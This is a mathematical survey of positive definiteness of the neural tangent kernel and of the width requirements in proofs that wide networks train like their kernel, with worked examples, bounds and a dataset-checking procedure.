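Fitting a particular set of targets does not require a positive definite kernel matrix. With a fixed kernel, training still reaches zero error on a singular matrix if the initial error has no component along the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Theorems assume that the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive because they cover all possible targets, including random ones.

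Proofs also need a lower bound on λ₀. If λ₀ is 10⁻¹², the matrix is still positive definite, but the slowest error component takes about 10¹² units of time to decay, and the width that proofs require grows as a power of 1/λ₀. Adding an input to a dataset never raises λ₀ and usually lowers it, so a useful bound shrinks slowly as n grows. Nguyen and colleagues remark that work on deep networks had typically assumed such a bound without proving it.

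### Conditions that guarantee it

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, it is enough that no two inputs are parallel, which means that none is a multiple of another. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved this for a network that trains only its hidden weights. The reason is geometric. For the hidden weights,

cᵀHc = 2 E|Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ 1ᵢ(w)|²,

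where w is a random weight vector and 1ᵢ(w) is 1 if a unit with these weights is active on xᵢ. Suppose this is zero. Then the sum inside is zero for almost every w. Now pick a w exactly perpendicular to x₁ but not to any other input, which is possible because no other input is parallel to x₁. Moving w slightly from one side of this boundary to the other switches the unit on for x₁ and changes nothing else, so the sum jumps by c₁x₁. It is zero on both sides, so c₁ = 0, and the same argument works for every other input.

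Training the output weights as well adds another positive semidefinite matrix to the kernel matrix, so it cannot lower λ₀. The value of λ₀ also depends on the scaling convention. Du and colleagues leave out the factor 2 and train only the hidden weights, so their λ₀ for two inputs at 60 degrees is 0.333, compared with 1.058 here.

A power series gives a different proof and an actual number. For one hidden layer, the kernel of two unit inputs with inner product ρ is

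Θ₁(ρ) = 1/π + ρ + 3ρ²/(2π) + 5ρ⁴/(24π) + …,

and all its coefficients are non-negative. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) uses the corresponding fact about κ₀ and κ₁, that neither series has a negative coefficient and both have infinitely many positive ones. Let P_r be the matrix with entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)^r. Each P_r is positive semidefinite, so H is at least as large as any single term b_r P_r of the series.

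If no two inputs are equal or opposite, increasing r shrinks the off-diagonal entries of P_r towards 0 while the diagonal stays at 1. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023) states that P_r is positive definite once its largest off-diagonal entry is below 1/(n − 1) in absolute value. Its smallest eigenvalue is then at least 1 − (n − 1)μ^r, where μ is the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| over i ≠ j. For 100 inputs with μ ≤ ½, adding up the terms from r = 8 onwards gives λ₀ ≥ 0.10. Random directions in 100 dimensions nearly always satisfy this limit on μ.

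For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues argue by induction. The kernel recursion is Θₕ = Θₕ₋₁Σ̇ₕ + Σₕ, and the entrywise product Θₕ₋₁Σ̇ₕ is always positive semidefinite, so Θₕ is positive definite whenever Σₕ is. If Σₕ₋₁ is positive definite, the normal variables u₁, …, uₙ that enter layer h can take any combination of values. If cᵀΣₕc were zero, Σᵢ cᵢσ(uᵢ) would be zero for every combination. As long as σ is not constant, changing one uᵢ at a time then shows that every cᵢ is zero, so Σₕ is positive definite.

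The induction has to start at the first hidden layer, where biases matter. A power series in ρ is positive definite on the unit sphere in every dimension exactly when it has infinitely many positive coefficients at even powers and infinitely many at odd powers. With a bias, the series is in ρ plus a constant, and expanding a high power of that sum produces all the lower powers, both even and odd. Without biases, the ReLU series above has only one odd term, ρ, so it does not meet the condition.

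A second hidden layer solves this problem. After one layer, the correlation κ₁(ρ) of two distinct unit inputs is at least 0 and less than 1, even if the inputs are opposite, so the argument with high powers works for the next layer. The kernel matrix of a bias-free ReLU network with at least two hidden layers is therefore positive definite whenever the unit inputs are distinct.

The most general result is in *The Positivity of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Carvalho, Costa and colleagues, 2024). It covers networks with one or more hidden layers and any activation function that is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and not a polynomial. If the network has biases, the limiting kernel matrix is positive definite for any distinct inputs, of any length. Without biases, the result also requires that no two inputs are proportional. Biases remove this requirement because a bias acts like an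 extra input entry fixed at 1, and two different inputs that both end in 1 can't be proportional.

Their proof shows why polynomials are the exception. Take inputs that are single numbers, with one hidden layer and biases. If the matrix were singular, there would be non-zero coefficients with

Σᵢ cᵢ σ(wxᵢ + b) = 0 for all w and b.

(Terms with cᵢ = 0 can be dropped beforehand.) Differentiate this once with respect to w and once with respect to b, multiply the second result by xₙ, and subtract it from the first. The last term cancels, leaving

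Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ − xₙ) σ′(wxᵢ + b) = 0

with one input fewer. After n − 1 rounds a single term remains, and it says that the (n − 1)th derivative of σ is zero everywhere. Only a polynomial has that property. ReLU does not have the derivatives this argument needs, so Carvalho and colleagues replace them with finite differences, which makes the full proof considerably longer.

These conditions apply to the standard kernel and do not always carry over to variants. For example, Jacobian-regularised training also penalises how strongly the output responds to the input, and the 2023 paper on this method proves that one of the standard conditions fails for the method's kernel.

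### Datasets and networks that break it

Repeated inputs are the simplest reason H can fail to be positive definite. If x₁ = x₂, the first two rows of H are equal, so (1, −1, 0, …, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. If the two copies have targets 1 and 0, the network's best prediction for both is ½, and training stops at a loss of ¼. If the targets agree, the duplicate does no harm beyond making H singular, and one can delete it. This problem occurs in bandit algorithms whenever a context is repeated in a later round.

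With a linear activation, σ(z) = z, the kernel matrix is singular whenever there are more inputs than input dimensions. In a suitable scaling, the covariance and the lower-layer term both equal x·x′, so the one-hidden-layer kernel is 2x·x′ and its matrix has rank at most d, the input dimension. Other polynomial activations also give singular matrices, but only with more inputs. For σ(z) = z², the kernel on unit inputs is proportional to 1 + 6ρ², which contains only quadratic functions of the input. In 10 dimensions, only 55 of these functions are linearly independent, so any 56 inputs give a singular matrix.

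The empirical matrix can be singular even if the limiting one is not. Since H = JJᵀ, its rank cannot exceed the number of parameters. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases, the bound is slightly lower, because scaling wᵣ up and aᵣ down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Each hidden unit therefore adds at most d to the rank, rather than d + 1, and the total is at most md. A network with d = 10 and m = 8 has 88 parameters, but its kernel matrix has rank at most 80, so on 100 inputs at least 20 eigenvalues are zero.

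Opposite inputs can also make the kernel matrix singular. A single opposite pair does not do so in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases, because no hidden unit is active on both inputs. The off-diagonal entry is then 0 and H is twice the identity matrix, so the condition that no two inputs are parallel is sufficient but not necessary. But *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) proves that the matrix is always singular when there are more than d opposite pairs.

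To see this, give the inputs x₁, …, x_N coefficients v₁, …, v_N, and give their opposites −v₁, …, −v_N. All the even powers in the series for Θ₁ cancel, and only the odd term ρ is left:

cᵀHc = 2 Σⱼₖ vⱼvₖ [Θ₁(ρⱼₖ) − Θ₁(−ρⱼₖ)] = 4|Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ|².

More than d vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so one can choose coefficients, not all zero, that make the last sum zero.

In two dimensions, H is not positive definite when the inputs are the six corners of a regular hexagon. Each row of H contains the values 2, 0.942, −0.058, 0, −0.058 and 0.942, in order around the hexagon. Their alternating sum is zero, so a network with this kernel makes no progress on the targets 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1.

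Making the network wider or training it differently doesn't help, because the limitation lies in what a bias-free network with one hidden layer can represent. ReLU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so

f(x) − f(−x) = √(2/m) Σᵣ aᵣ wᵣ·x,

which is linear in x for any weights. On a circle, functions split into waves, and the alternating targets follow a wave with three full periods. The network can represent a wave with one period, which is linear in x, but no wave with three, five or any higher odd number of periods. The same restriction holds in higher dimensions, where spherical harmonics take the place of waves. The frequencies that remain differ in how fast the network learns them.

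The 2020 paper concludes that the NTK is not strictly positive definite on the sphere, while Jacot and colleagues proved that it is. Both results hold, but for different networks. Adding biases or a second hidden layer removes the zero eigenvalue of the hexagon's kernel matrix.

### Inputs that nearly coincide

Exact failures are rare in practice. Du and colleagues point out that in most real datasets no two inputs are parallel. But λ₀ can be positive and still very small when two inputs are close. For two unit inputs at angle φ and one hidden layer, the smaller eigenvalue is 2 − Θ₁(cos φ), as long as φ is at most 90 degrees:

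| Angle | Smallest eigenvalue | Time to halve the error in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.058 | 0.66 |
| 30° | 0.397 | 1.7 |
| 10° | 0.085 | 8.2 |
| 1° | 0.0059 | 118 |
| 0.1° | 0.00056 | 1,240 |

For small angles in radians, the eigenvalue is close to φ/π + φ². The term φ/π comes from the kink in ReLU. A random hidden unit has probability φ/π of being active on exactly one of the two inputs, and the difference between such a unit's gradients on the two inputs does not shrink with φ. A network with a smooth activation function has no such units, so its gradients differ by an amount proportional to φ and the eigenvalue falls as φ², which puts the matrix closer to singular at small angles than with ReLU.

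Small eigenvalues also make the kernel predictor sensitive to errors in the targets. With targets 1 and 0, the coefficients H⁻¹y are 0.64 and −0.30 when the inputs are 60 degrees apart, and about 85.4 and −85.2 when they are 1 degree apart. At 1 degree, an error of 0.01 in one target changes both coefficients by about 0.85, which is more than the size of either coefficient at 60 degrees.

More inputs cannot repair a close pair. For any two training inputs i and k,

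λ₀ ≤ ½(Hᵢᵢ + Hₖₖ) − Hᵢₖ,

because the right-hand side is the value of cᵀHc for a unit vector c with entries 1/√2 and −1/√2. In a dataset of a million photographs, a single pair at 1 degree keeps λ₀ below 0.006 for a network with one hidden layer.

Depth helps somewhat, because the bound from a close pair grows to roughly L(L + 1)/2 times φ/π with L hidden layers. For a pair 1 degree apart, the bound with ten hidden layers is about 0.30, or 2.7% of the diagonal entry 11, compared with 0.3% of the diagonal for one hidden layer.

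### Lower bounds and what they assume about the data

A pair of inputs that are close together gives an upper bound on λ₀. Lower bounds are harder to prove because they must cover every combination of inputs, and most assume that the inputs are random.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the inputs are drawn independently from a mean-zero distribution under which every smooth enough function of the input stays close to its average. Normal distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere qualify. For inputs rescaled to length about 1, their theorem shows that the limiting λ₀ lies between a positive constant and a constant times L, with high probability. The proof adds up the smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrices Σₕ and bounds each one using high powers, as in the calculation for 100 inputs above.

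The theorem requires d to grow with n. For each even power r, its probability is close to 1 only if d is well above n^(2/(r − 0.5)), which is roughly n^0.57 for r = 4 and n^0.27 for r = 8. A larger r therefore allows more data for a given d, but it makes the constant in the bound smaller, by a factor of about 7 from r = 4 to r = 8. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so no two are close together. For real data with near-duplicates, a constant lower bound can be false.

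Their bound for finite networks requires only one layer, in any position, to have somewhat more than n units. The other layers can be much narrower. Combining the limiting bound with the convergence rate of Arora and colleagues would require a width of order n⁴ in every layer.

*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) allows any inputs on the unit sphere in d ≥ 3 dimensions, not just random ones. Here δ is the smallest distance from any input to another input or to the negative of another input. For one hidden layer, the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order δ²/d³, up to logarithmic factors, if the network is wide enough. It is at most of order δ′, the distance between the two closest inputs.

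For inputs spread uniformly at random over the sphere, this puts the eigenvalue between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), again up to constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs in 10 dimensions, the bounds are 0.017 and 0.13. In 3 dimensions they are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, so the guarantee is weak when the inputs are densely packed. The two bounds agree, up to the same factors, once d grows like log n.

The lower bound is useful for showing how the eigenvalue scales, but not for estimating its value. For two inputs 1 degree apart in three dimensions, the expression in Karhadkar and colleagues' theorem is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, leaving out an unspecified constant factor, while the exact eigenvalue is 0.0059.

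Biases make opposite inputs harmless. In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) use this to extend the separation argument to inputs that don't lie on a sphere. They append a 1 to each input and rescale the result to length 1. If the original inputs lie within distance A of the origin, the last entry of every rescaled input is at least 1/√(A² + 1), so no two are close to opposite. For random inputs with a bounded density, they show that λ₀ is at least of order n^(−8/d), up to logarithmic factors. The proof keeps only the output-weight part of the kernel, for which the separation bound is of order δ⁴. The hidden-weight part has a bound of order δ², and keeping it would improve the rate to n^(−4/d).

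*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on how wide a finite network must be for the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel matrix to be large enough. For one hidden layer and inputs uniform on the sphere, Montanari and Zhong proved a constant lower bound on this eigenvalue when the number of parameters exceeds n by little more than a logarithmic factor. This is close to the minimum needed for full rank. Bombari and colleagues extended the result to deep networks with smooth activations, where the product of the last two hidden widths has to exceed n by logarithmic factors, so about √n units per layer can be enough. Banerjee and colleagues need a width of about n log² n, and their bound fails with probability of order 1/m.

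Tsipory and colleagues improve the probability in the result of Banerjee and colleagues, but not the size of the eigenvalue. The probability that their bound fails falls exponentially in m once m is large compared with n. They needed this because they study training with added noise, where rare bad initialisations can dominate an average. The theorem covers smooth, bounded activations such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that λ₁, the smallest eigenvalue of the first hidden layer's covariance matrix, is positive, and proves that the kernel matrix of the whole network is then positive definite with high probability.

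The table gives the bounds for inputs of length about 1 and the NTK parameterisation, except where noted, and leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Result | Network | Data | Smallest eigenvalue at least of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | deep ReLU, one layer of width n | random and concentrated, n at most polynomial in d | 1 |
| Montanari and Zhong | one hidden layer, md above n | uniform on the sphere, n at most polynomial in d | 1 |
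| Bombari and colleagues | deep, smooth activation | random and concentrated, d at least √n | product of the last two hidden widths, without rescaling |
| Banerjee and colleagues | deep, width n | λ₁ positive | 1 if λ₁ is constant |
| Tsipory and colleagues | deep, smooth and bounded activation, width n/λ₁ | λ₁ positive | λ₁ |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | any on the sphere with separation δ | δ²/d³ |
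| Karhadkar and colleagues | deep ReLU, widths not increasing | any on the sphere with separation δ | δ⁴/d³ |
| El Khoury and colleagues | ReLU with biases, one hidden layer, infinite width | random with bounded density | n^(−8/d) |

Tsipory and colleagues describe the data condition in Montanari and Zhong's theorem as n being polynomial in d, while Karhadkar and colleagues state the stricter requirement that d be at least of order √n.

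### Testing a dataset

None of these bounds replaces computing λ₀ for the actual dataset, which is feasible for up to a few tens of thousands of inputs. A reasonable procedure follows.

1. Remove exact duplicates. If the copies have different targets, no network can fit them all, and one has to average the targets or accept a positive training error. Without biases, treat inputs that are positive multiples of each other in the same way after rescaling them to length 1.

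2. Find the closest pair and insert its kernel value into the upper bound ½(Hᵢᵢ + Hₖₖ) − Hᵢₖ. If this is already too small for the theorem in question, there is no need to compute anything else. For a one-hidden-layer network without biases, also count the pairs that are nearly opposite. More than d of them make λ₀ close to zero even if no two inputs are close.

3. Compute the kernel matrix with the recursion in double precision, and find its smallest eigenvalue with a routine for symmetric matrices. For very close inputs, compute the angle as 2 arcsin(|x − x′|/2). The formula arccos(x·x′) magnifies rounding errors near 1, and in single precision it can be wrong by about 0.02 degrees.

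4. Compare the result with the rounding error, which is at least about the machine precision times the largest eigenvalue. For 10,000 nearly perpendicular inputs and one hidden layer, most entries of H are close to 1/π, so the largest eigenvalue is about 3,200. The error is then around 10⁻¹² in double precision but 4 × 10⁻⁴ in single precision, almost as large as the eigenvalue for a pair at 0.1 degrees. An exact kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so a negative result shows that rounding has swamped the true value.

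5. Repeat the calculation on random subsets of, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 inputs. A theorem about growing n needs the trend, and one value does not show it. If the full dataset is too large, λ₀ for any subset is still an upper bound on λ₀ for the whole.

6. If the claim concerns a particular finite network, compute its empirical kernel matrix too, for several random initialisations. Check first that the rank limit (md for one hidden layer without biases) is at least n.

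Passing the test at initialisation does not show that the eigenvalue stays positive during training, although it can stay positive even when the kernel changes. When Tsipory and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer and added noise, the gradients moved far from their initial directions, but the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of hidden activations stayed well above zero.

If λ₀ is too small, the usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which replaces H by H + rI for some r > 0. This raises every eigenvalue by r, so the inverse always exists and no coefficient can grow by more than a factor 1/r. But the predictor then fits only a fraction λ/(λ + r) of the target's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. With r = 0.01 and targets 1 and 0, the predictions on the training inputs are 0.99 and 0.003 when the inputs are 60 degrees apart, and 0.68 and 0.31 when they are 1 degree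 apart.

Adding r in the code therefore does not make a theorem that needs λ₀ > 0 apply. A linearised network with zero initial output reaches the ridge predictor if its training loss includes the penalty (r/2)|θ − θ₀|² for moving away from the initial weights. Without that penalty, the original H still governs training, and the error components with tiny eigenvalues shrink as slowly as before.

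## Proving that a wide network trains like its kernel

If λ₀ is positive, training with the limiting kernel brings the error to zero. To show that a finite-width network does the same, one has to prove that its empirical kernel matrix H(t) stays close to the limiting one while the weights change. This is difficult because three conditions depend on one another. H(t) stays close if the weights move little, the weights move little if the error falls fast, and the error falls fast if H(t) stays close. In 2018 Du and colleagues proved that all three hold throughout training for a network with one hidden layer if it is wide enough, and many later proofs follow the same plan.

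### Four lemmas for one hidden layer

Du and colleagues leave out the factor 2, set each output weight aᵣ to +1 or −1 at random, and train only the hidden weights. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x).

Since aᵣ² = 1, entry (i, j) of H(t) is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs at time t. The weights therefore affect H only through which units are active on which inputs, so they can move without changing H as long as no wᵣ·xᵢ changes sign. In this subsection and the next, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limit of H, and δ is the failure probability allowed for each step.

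At the start, each entry of H is an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1. With high probability, all n² entries lie within order √(log(n/δ)/m) of their limits. If no entry of an n by n matrix changes by more than ε, no eigenvalue changes by more than nε. Setting nε to λ₀/4 gives the first lemma, that the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ₀ when the width is of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ).

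Now suppose that no weight vector has moved further than R from its start. Because xᵢ has length 1, a unit can have switched on or off for xᵢ only if |wᵣ(0)·xᵢ| < R. This inner product is a standard normal variable, so it lies in that interval with probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. An entry of H changes only through units that switch on one of its two inputs, so its expected change is at most 1.6R. Over all n² entries this adds up to 1.6n²R. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so the total change is at most 1.6n²R/δ with probability 1 − δ. It stays below λ₀/4 if

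R = cδλ₀/n²,

with c about 0.16, and the smallest eigenvalue then stays above λ₀/2. This second lemma counts every unit that could have switched, whichever way its weights moved. It therefore applies to trained weights, although these depend on the random start.

The third lemma assumes that the smallest eigenvalue has been at least λ₀/2 up to time t. The squared error |u − y|² has then fallen at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). The gradient for one hidden unit is 1/√m times a sum of at most n inputs, each weighted by its training error, so the unit's weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)·|u − y|. This speed decays exponentially, and the total distance can never exceed

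R′ = 2√n |u(0) − y| / (√m λ₀),

however long training lasts. (Du and colleagues omit the 2, which makes no difference to the orders of magnitude.)

The last lemma shows that if R′ < R, no weight vector ever reaches distance R. Suppose one did, and consider the first moment when this happens. Until then all weight vectors were within R, so the smallest eigenvalue was at least λ₀/2, which means no weight vector had moved further than R′. But R′ is less than R, which is a contradiction. The error therefore keeps falling exponentially throughout training.

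### What width the proof needs

The permitted distance R does not depend on the width, because the fraction of units that switch depends on how far their weights move, not on how many units there are. The actual distance is at most R′, which shrinks as 1/√m because the change in output is spread across more units. R′ is therefore below R in any wide enough network. In a narrow network R′ exceeds R and the proof does not apply, though training may still succeed.

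Solving R′ < R for the width gives an order of n⁵|u(0) − y|²/(λ₀⁴δ²). The initial squared error has a mean of order n, so by Markov's inequality again it is at most of order n/δ, and the requirement becomes

m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

With constants and δ left out, the required width for two inputs 60 degrees apart (λ₀ = 1/3) is 2⁶ × 3⁴, or about 5,000 neurons. For two inputs 1 degree apart, λ₀ is 0.0029 and the required width is about 10¹². For 1,000 inputs with λ₀ = 0.1, it is 10²².

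Even the figure of 5,000 understates what the proof requires. With the constants above and δ = 0.1 in both uses of Markov's inequality, the proof needs about 8 × 10⁸ neurons for the two inputs at 60 degrees with targets 1 and 0. The network itself needs far fewer. If its output starts at zero and the kernel is frozen at its limit, no weight vector moves further than 2.25/√m. With 1,000 neurons this is 0.07, so at most about 6% of the units can switch between active and inactive on either input, and the smallest eigenvalue cannot fall from 0.33 to much below 0.2. The proof's bound is loose mainly because it adds up the changes in all the kernel matrix's entries as if each one lowered the eigenvalue.

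In 2018 Du and colleagues tested the lemmas on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random targets. As they widened the network, fewer units switched, the largest distance any weight vector moved shrank, and the error fell faster. For such inputs λ₀ is close to ¼, so the theorem would require a width of order 10²⁰. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't test the exponents in the theorem's width requirement.

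Extending the proof to trained output weights and finite step sizes requires little extra width. Training the output weights too multiplies the required width by a factor log(m/δ). Finite steps are harder to handle because a unit that switches partway through a step changes the output in a way the kernel does not describe. Du and colleagues set aside all units that start close enough to a boundary to switch, treat their contribution as an error, and apply the kernel equation to the rest. The required width keeps the same order, and the squared error shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ₀/2 at each step, provided that the step size η is of order λ₀/n². For 1,000 inputs with λ₀ = 0.1, this step size is 10⁻⁷, and reducing the squared error by a factor of e can take 2 × 10⁸ steps. With a frozen kernel, a step size just below 4/n = 0.004 would be safe.

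### How later work lowered the requirement

Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang had already used the fact that few units switch, but the width their proof required grew as the target error shrank, so it did not guarantee that any finite network would reach zero error. Du and colleagues removed this dependence. They also expected that their exponents could be lowered, since they had used only the simplest probability bounds. Zhao Song and Xin Yang soon lowered the width's dependence on n to n⁴ in the same setting and replaced the cube of 1/δ with a logarithm, according to the survey of earlier bounds in He (2022), *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets*.

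Larger reductions came from changing the assumptions. With a smooth activation function, no unit switches abruptly, so the gradients change in proportion to the change in the weights. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi needed only about n² parameters for such networks, or n²/d neurons. Chaehwan Song and colleagues lowered the number of neurons to n^(5/3)/d for bounded activation functions.

Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, kept ReLU but avoided counting switches. The output weights contribute the matrix FFᵀ to the kernel matrix, where row i of F contains the last hidden layer's activations on input i. All other contributions are positive semidefinite, so the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue is at least that of FFᵀ. ReLU never changes by more than its argument does, so a bound on the movement of the weights also bounds the change in F, regardless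 of which units switch. However, the argument requires training the output weights, and it ignores whatever the hidden weights contribute to the kernel.

Nguyen's proof allows the last hidden layer to have as few as n neurons, and is the best-known "linear width" result for deep ReLU networks. But it holds only for special starting weights. Nguyen sets the output weights to zero and multiplies the hidden weights by a large constant. The activations are then so large that tiny output weights can fit the data, and the hidden weights barely have to change. In effect, gradient descent solves a linear regression on fixed random features.

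With ordinary random weights and one hidden layer, the required width rises to order n². The proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of FFᵀ, which is of order m, to exceed a product of terms for the size of the data, the size of the weights and the initial error. That product is of order n√m, so √m must be at least of order n. For deep networks, the last hidden layer needs about n³ neurons times the cube of the input dimension or of the other widths, whichever is larger. The output weights also have to start smaller than usual.

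Andrea Montanari and Yiqiao Zhong came closest to the minimum width. For inputs uniform on a sphere, the width in their eigenvalue bound, about n/d neurons, is also enough for training to reach zero error. But Tsipory and colleagues point out that the output must then be multiplied by an extra factor of at least n/√(md), which is about √n when md is close to n. With such a large factor, tiny weight changes can fit the data, so the network stays near its linearisation.

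The table compares these results for n = 1,000 and d = 100. It treats λ₀ as a constant and leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Network | Order of width | Example | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ | no two inputs parallel |
| Song and Yang | one hidden layer, ReLU | n⁴ | 10¹² | only hidden weights trained |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | one hidden layer | n²/d | 10⁴ | smooth activation, fixed output weights |
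| Song and colleagues | one hidden layer | n^(5/3)/d | 10³ | bounded activation |
| Nguyen | one hidden layer, ReLU | n² | 10⁶ | random inputs |
| Nguyen | deep ReLU, other widths at most d | n³d³ | 10¹⁵ | random inputs, small output weights |
| Montanari and Zhong | one hidden layer | n/d | 10 | uniform inputs, large output factor |

For deep networks the early width requirements were much higher, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to all later layers. Tsipory and colleagues list n⁴ for a follow-up by Simon Du, Jason Lee and colleagues. For stochastic gradient descent, they list n²⁴ for the paper by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues and n¹⁷ for the one by Difan Zou and colleagues. Nguyen gives n⁸ for the same two papers with full gradient descent. These figures are sufficient conditions and not a realistic guide to choosing a width. A lower figure often reflects a more convenient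 assumption.

For classification, a margin assumption can replace the condition λ₀ > 0. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) assume that a fixed direction in the space of gradient features separates the two classes with margin γ. They use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), which is small when the output is large and has the correct sign. A width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, up to logarithms, is then enough for L hidden layers. This width depends on n only through the logarithms and γ. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky had already shown that a width of order 1/γ⁸ is enough for one hidden layer.

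Whether this is an improvement depends on the labels. For labels of ±1, some vector v has inner product yᵢ with each gradient ∇f(xᵢ), and the shortest such v has squared length yᵀH⁻¹y, which is at most n/λ₀. Dividing this v by its length gives a margin of at least √(λ₀/n). With random labels, for example, 1/γ⁸ can therefore be as large as n⁴/λ₀⁴, or 10¹⁶ in the example with 1,000 inputs. If the classes are well separated, γ does not have to shrink as n grows, and the same width works for a dataset of any practical size.

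The proof by Li and colleagues also relies on a weaker condition than a stable kernel matrix. It compares the trained weights with reference weights that have low loss and lie near the initial ones. Near the initial weights, the network is almost linear in its parameters, with an error that shrinks as m^(−1/6), which is enough to show that gradient descent stays near the reference. This slow rate helps explain the large power of 1/γ. The average training loss falls as 1/(γ²T) over T steps, not exponentially, and T has to be fixed in advance. The logistic loss never reaches zero at finite weights, so without regularisation the weights keep growing and eventually leave any neighbourhood of their initial values.

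### From fitting the data to learning the same function

A network can reach zero training error without learning the function that kernel regression predicts. The proof above keeps H(t) within λ₀/2 of its limit. For two inputs at 60 degrees, this tolerance and the limiting off-diagonal entry are both 1/6, so the entry could fall almost to zero or almost double. Either change would alter predictions at new inputs. Increasing the width reduces the change in H(t), which Du and colleagues describe as of order 1/√m, but their theorem covers only the training error.

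Working out what a network predicts at a new input x also requires tracking the kernel values between x and the training inputs, which determine how much each training error moves the prediction. To match the kernel predictor within ε, all the kernel values have to stay within a tolerance that shrinks with ε, whereas fitting the training data only requires a fixed tolerance.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel becomes constant as the widths go to infinity, but only over a training period whose length is fixed before taking that limit. For a network of given width, the theorem does not cover late times, when the slowest error components may still be shrinking. It is more general than the other results in that the training signal does not have to come from a fixed set of targets, as long as its total size over the period stays bounded. The theorem therefore also covers a network whose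 training signal comes from a second network.

Arora and colleagues proved the equivalence for finite width and unlimited training time. They take a ReLU network with L hidden layers of equal width m and multiply its output by a small constant κ so that the output starts near zero. For any fixed test input of length 1, the fully trained network and the kernel predictor then differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The width must exceed some polynomial in 1/κ, L, 1/λ₀, n and log(1/δ), where 1/κ is itself polynomial in 1/ε and log(n/δ). Because the required width depends on δ only through logarithms, the result extends to a very large set of test inputs simultaneously, which is enough to show that the two predictors have nearly the same test error.

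The proof splits the difference between the two predictors into errors in the kernel at the start and errors that build up during training. The theorem doesn't specify the exponents of its polynomial, so it doesn't give a width for a particular dataset, as the bound n⁶/λ₀⁴ does. It does justify using the kernel to study test error. A convergence theorem alone wouldn't justify this, because it doesn't determine which function the network learns. For smooth activation functions, the earlier result that a network stays within order 1/√m of its linearisation serves a similar purpose.

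### Depth relative to width

All these theorems assume that the depth is fixed or that the width grows much faster than the depth. If the depth is comparable to the width, the empirical kernel varies substantially from one random initialization to another, even when both are large. A short calculation shows why for a ReLU network at the standard initial scale.

Let |gₕ|² be the squared length of the activations in layer h for one input. Given the previous layer, the m entries of zₕ are independent normal variables, so

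|gₕ|² = |gₕ₋₁|² × (2/m) Σᵣ σ(ζᵣ)²,

where the ζᵣ are independent standard normal variables. The random factor on the right has mean 1 and variance 5/m, because 2σ(ζ)² has mean 1 and mean square 6. It is independent of all earlier layers. After L layers the squared length is a product of L such factors, with mean 1 and mean square

(1 + 5/m)^L ≈ e^(5L/m).

Averaging over a wide layer makes each factor close to 1, but the small errors compound from layer to layer. The squared length |g_L|² is the output weights' contribution to the kernel's diagonal. Each other layer's contribution is also a product of about L factors, some from the forward pass and some from backpropagation, each with variance 5/m.

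With 100 hidden layers of 10,000 units, L/m is 0.01 and the standard deviation of |g_L|² is 23% of its mean. With 1,000 units per layer, the standard deviation rises to 81% of the mean. At L = m it is about 12 times the mean, and the typical value is about 0.08, because a few rare networks with very large activations account for most of the average. Making both depth and width ten times larger changes none of these figures.

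In 2019 Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved that, in a randomly initialized ReLU network, the kernel's standard deviation and its expected change after the first training step both grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. A network with depth comparable to its width therefore has a kernel that varies between initializations and changes during training.

The fluctuations also depend on the initial variances. Mariia Seleznova and Gitta Kutyniok showed in 2022 that the fluctuations grow exponentially with depth on the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase, but not in the ordered phase, where the initial weights are smaller. In a network with biases, small weights make the signal from distant layers fade while the biases add new signal at every layer, so only a few random factors affect the kernel. However, as described earlier, the kernel matrix in this phase becomes singular as depth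 grows.

A deep network maps all inputs to vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so much of the random factor is common to every entry of H. This common part affects the speed of training but not the predictions.

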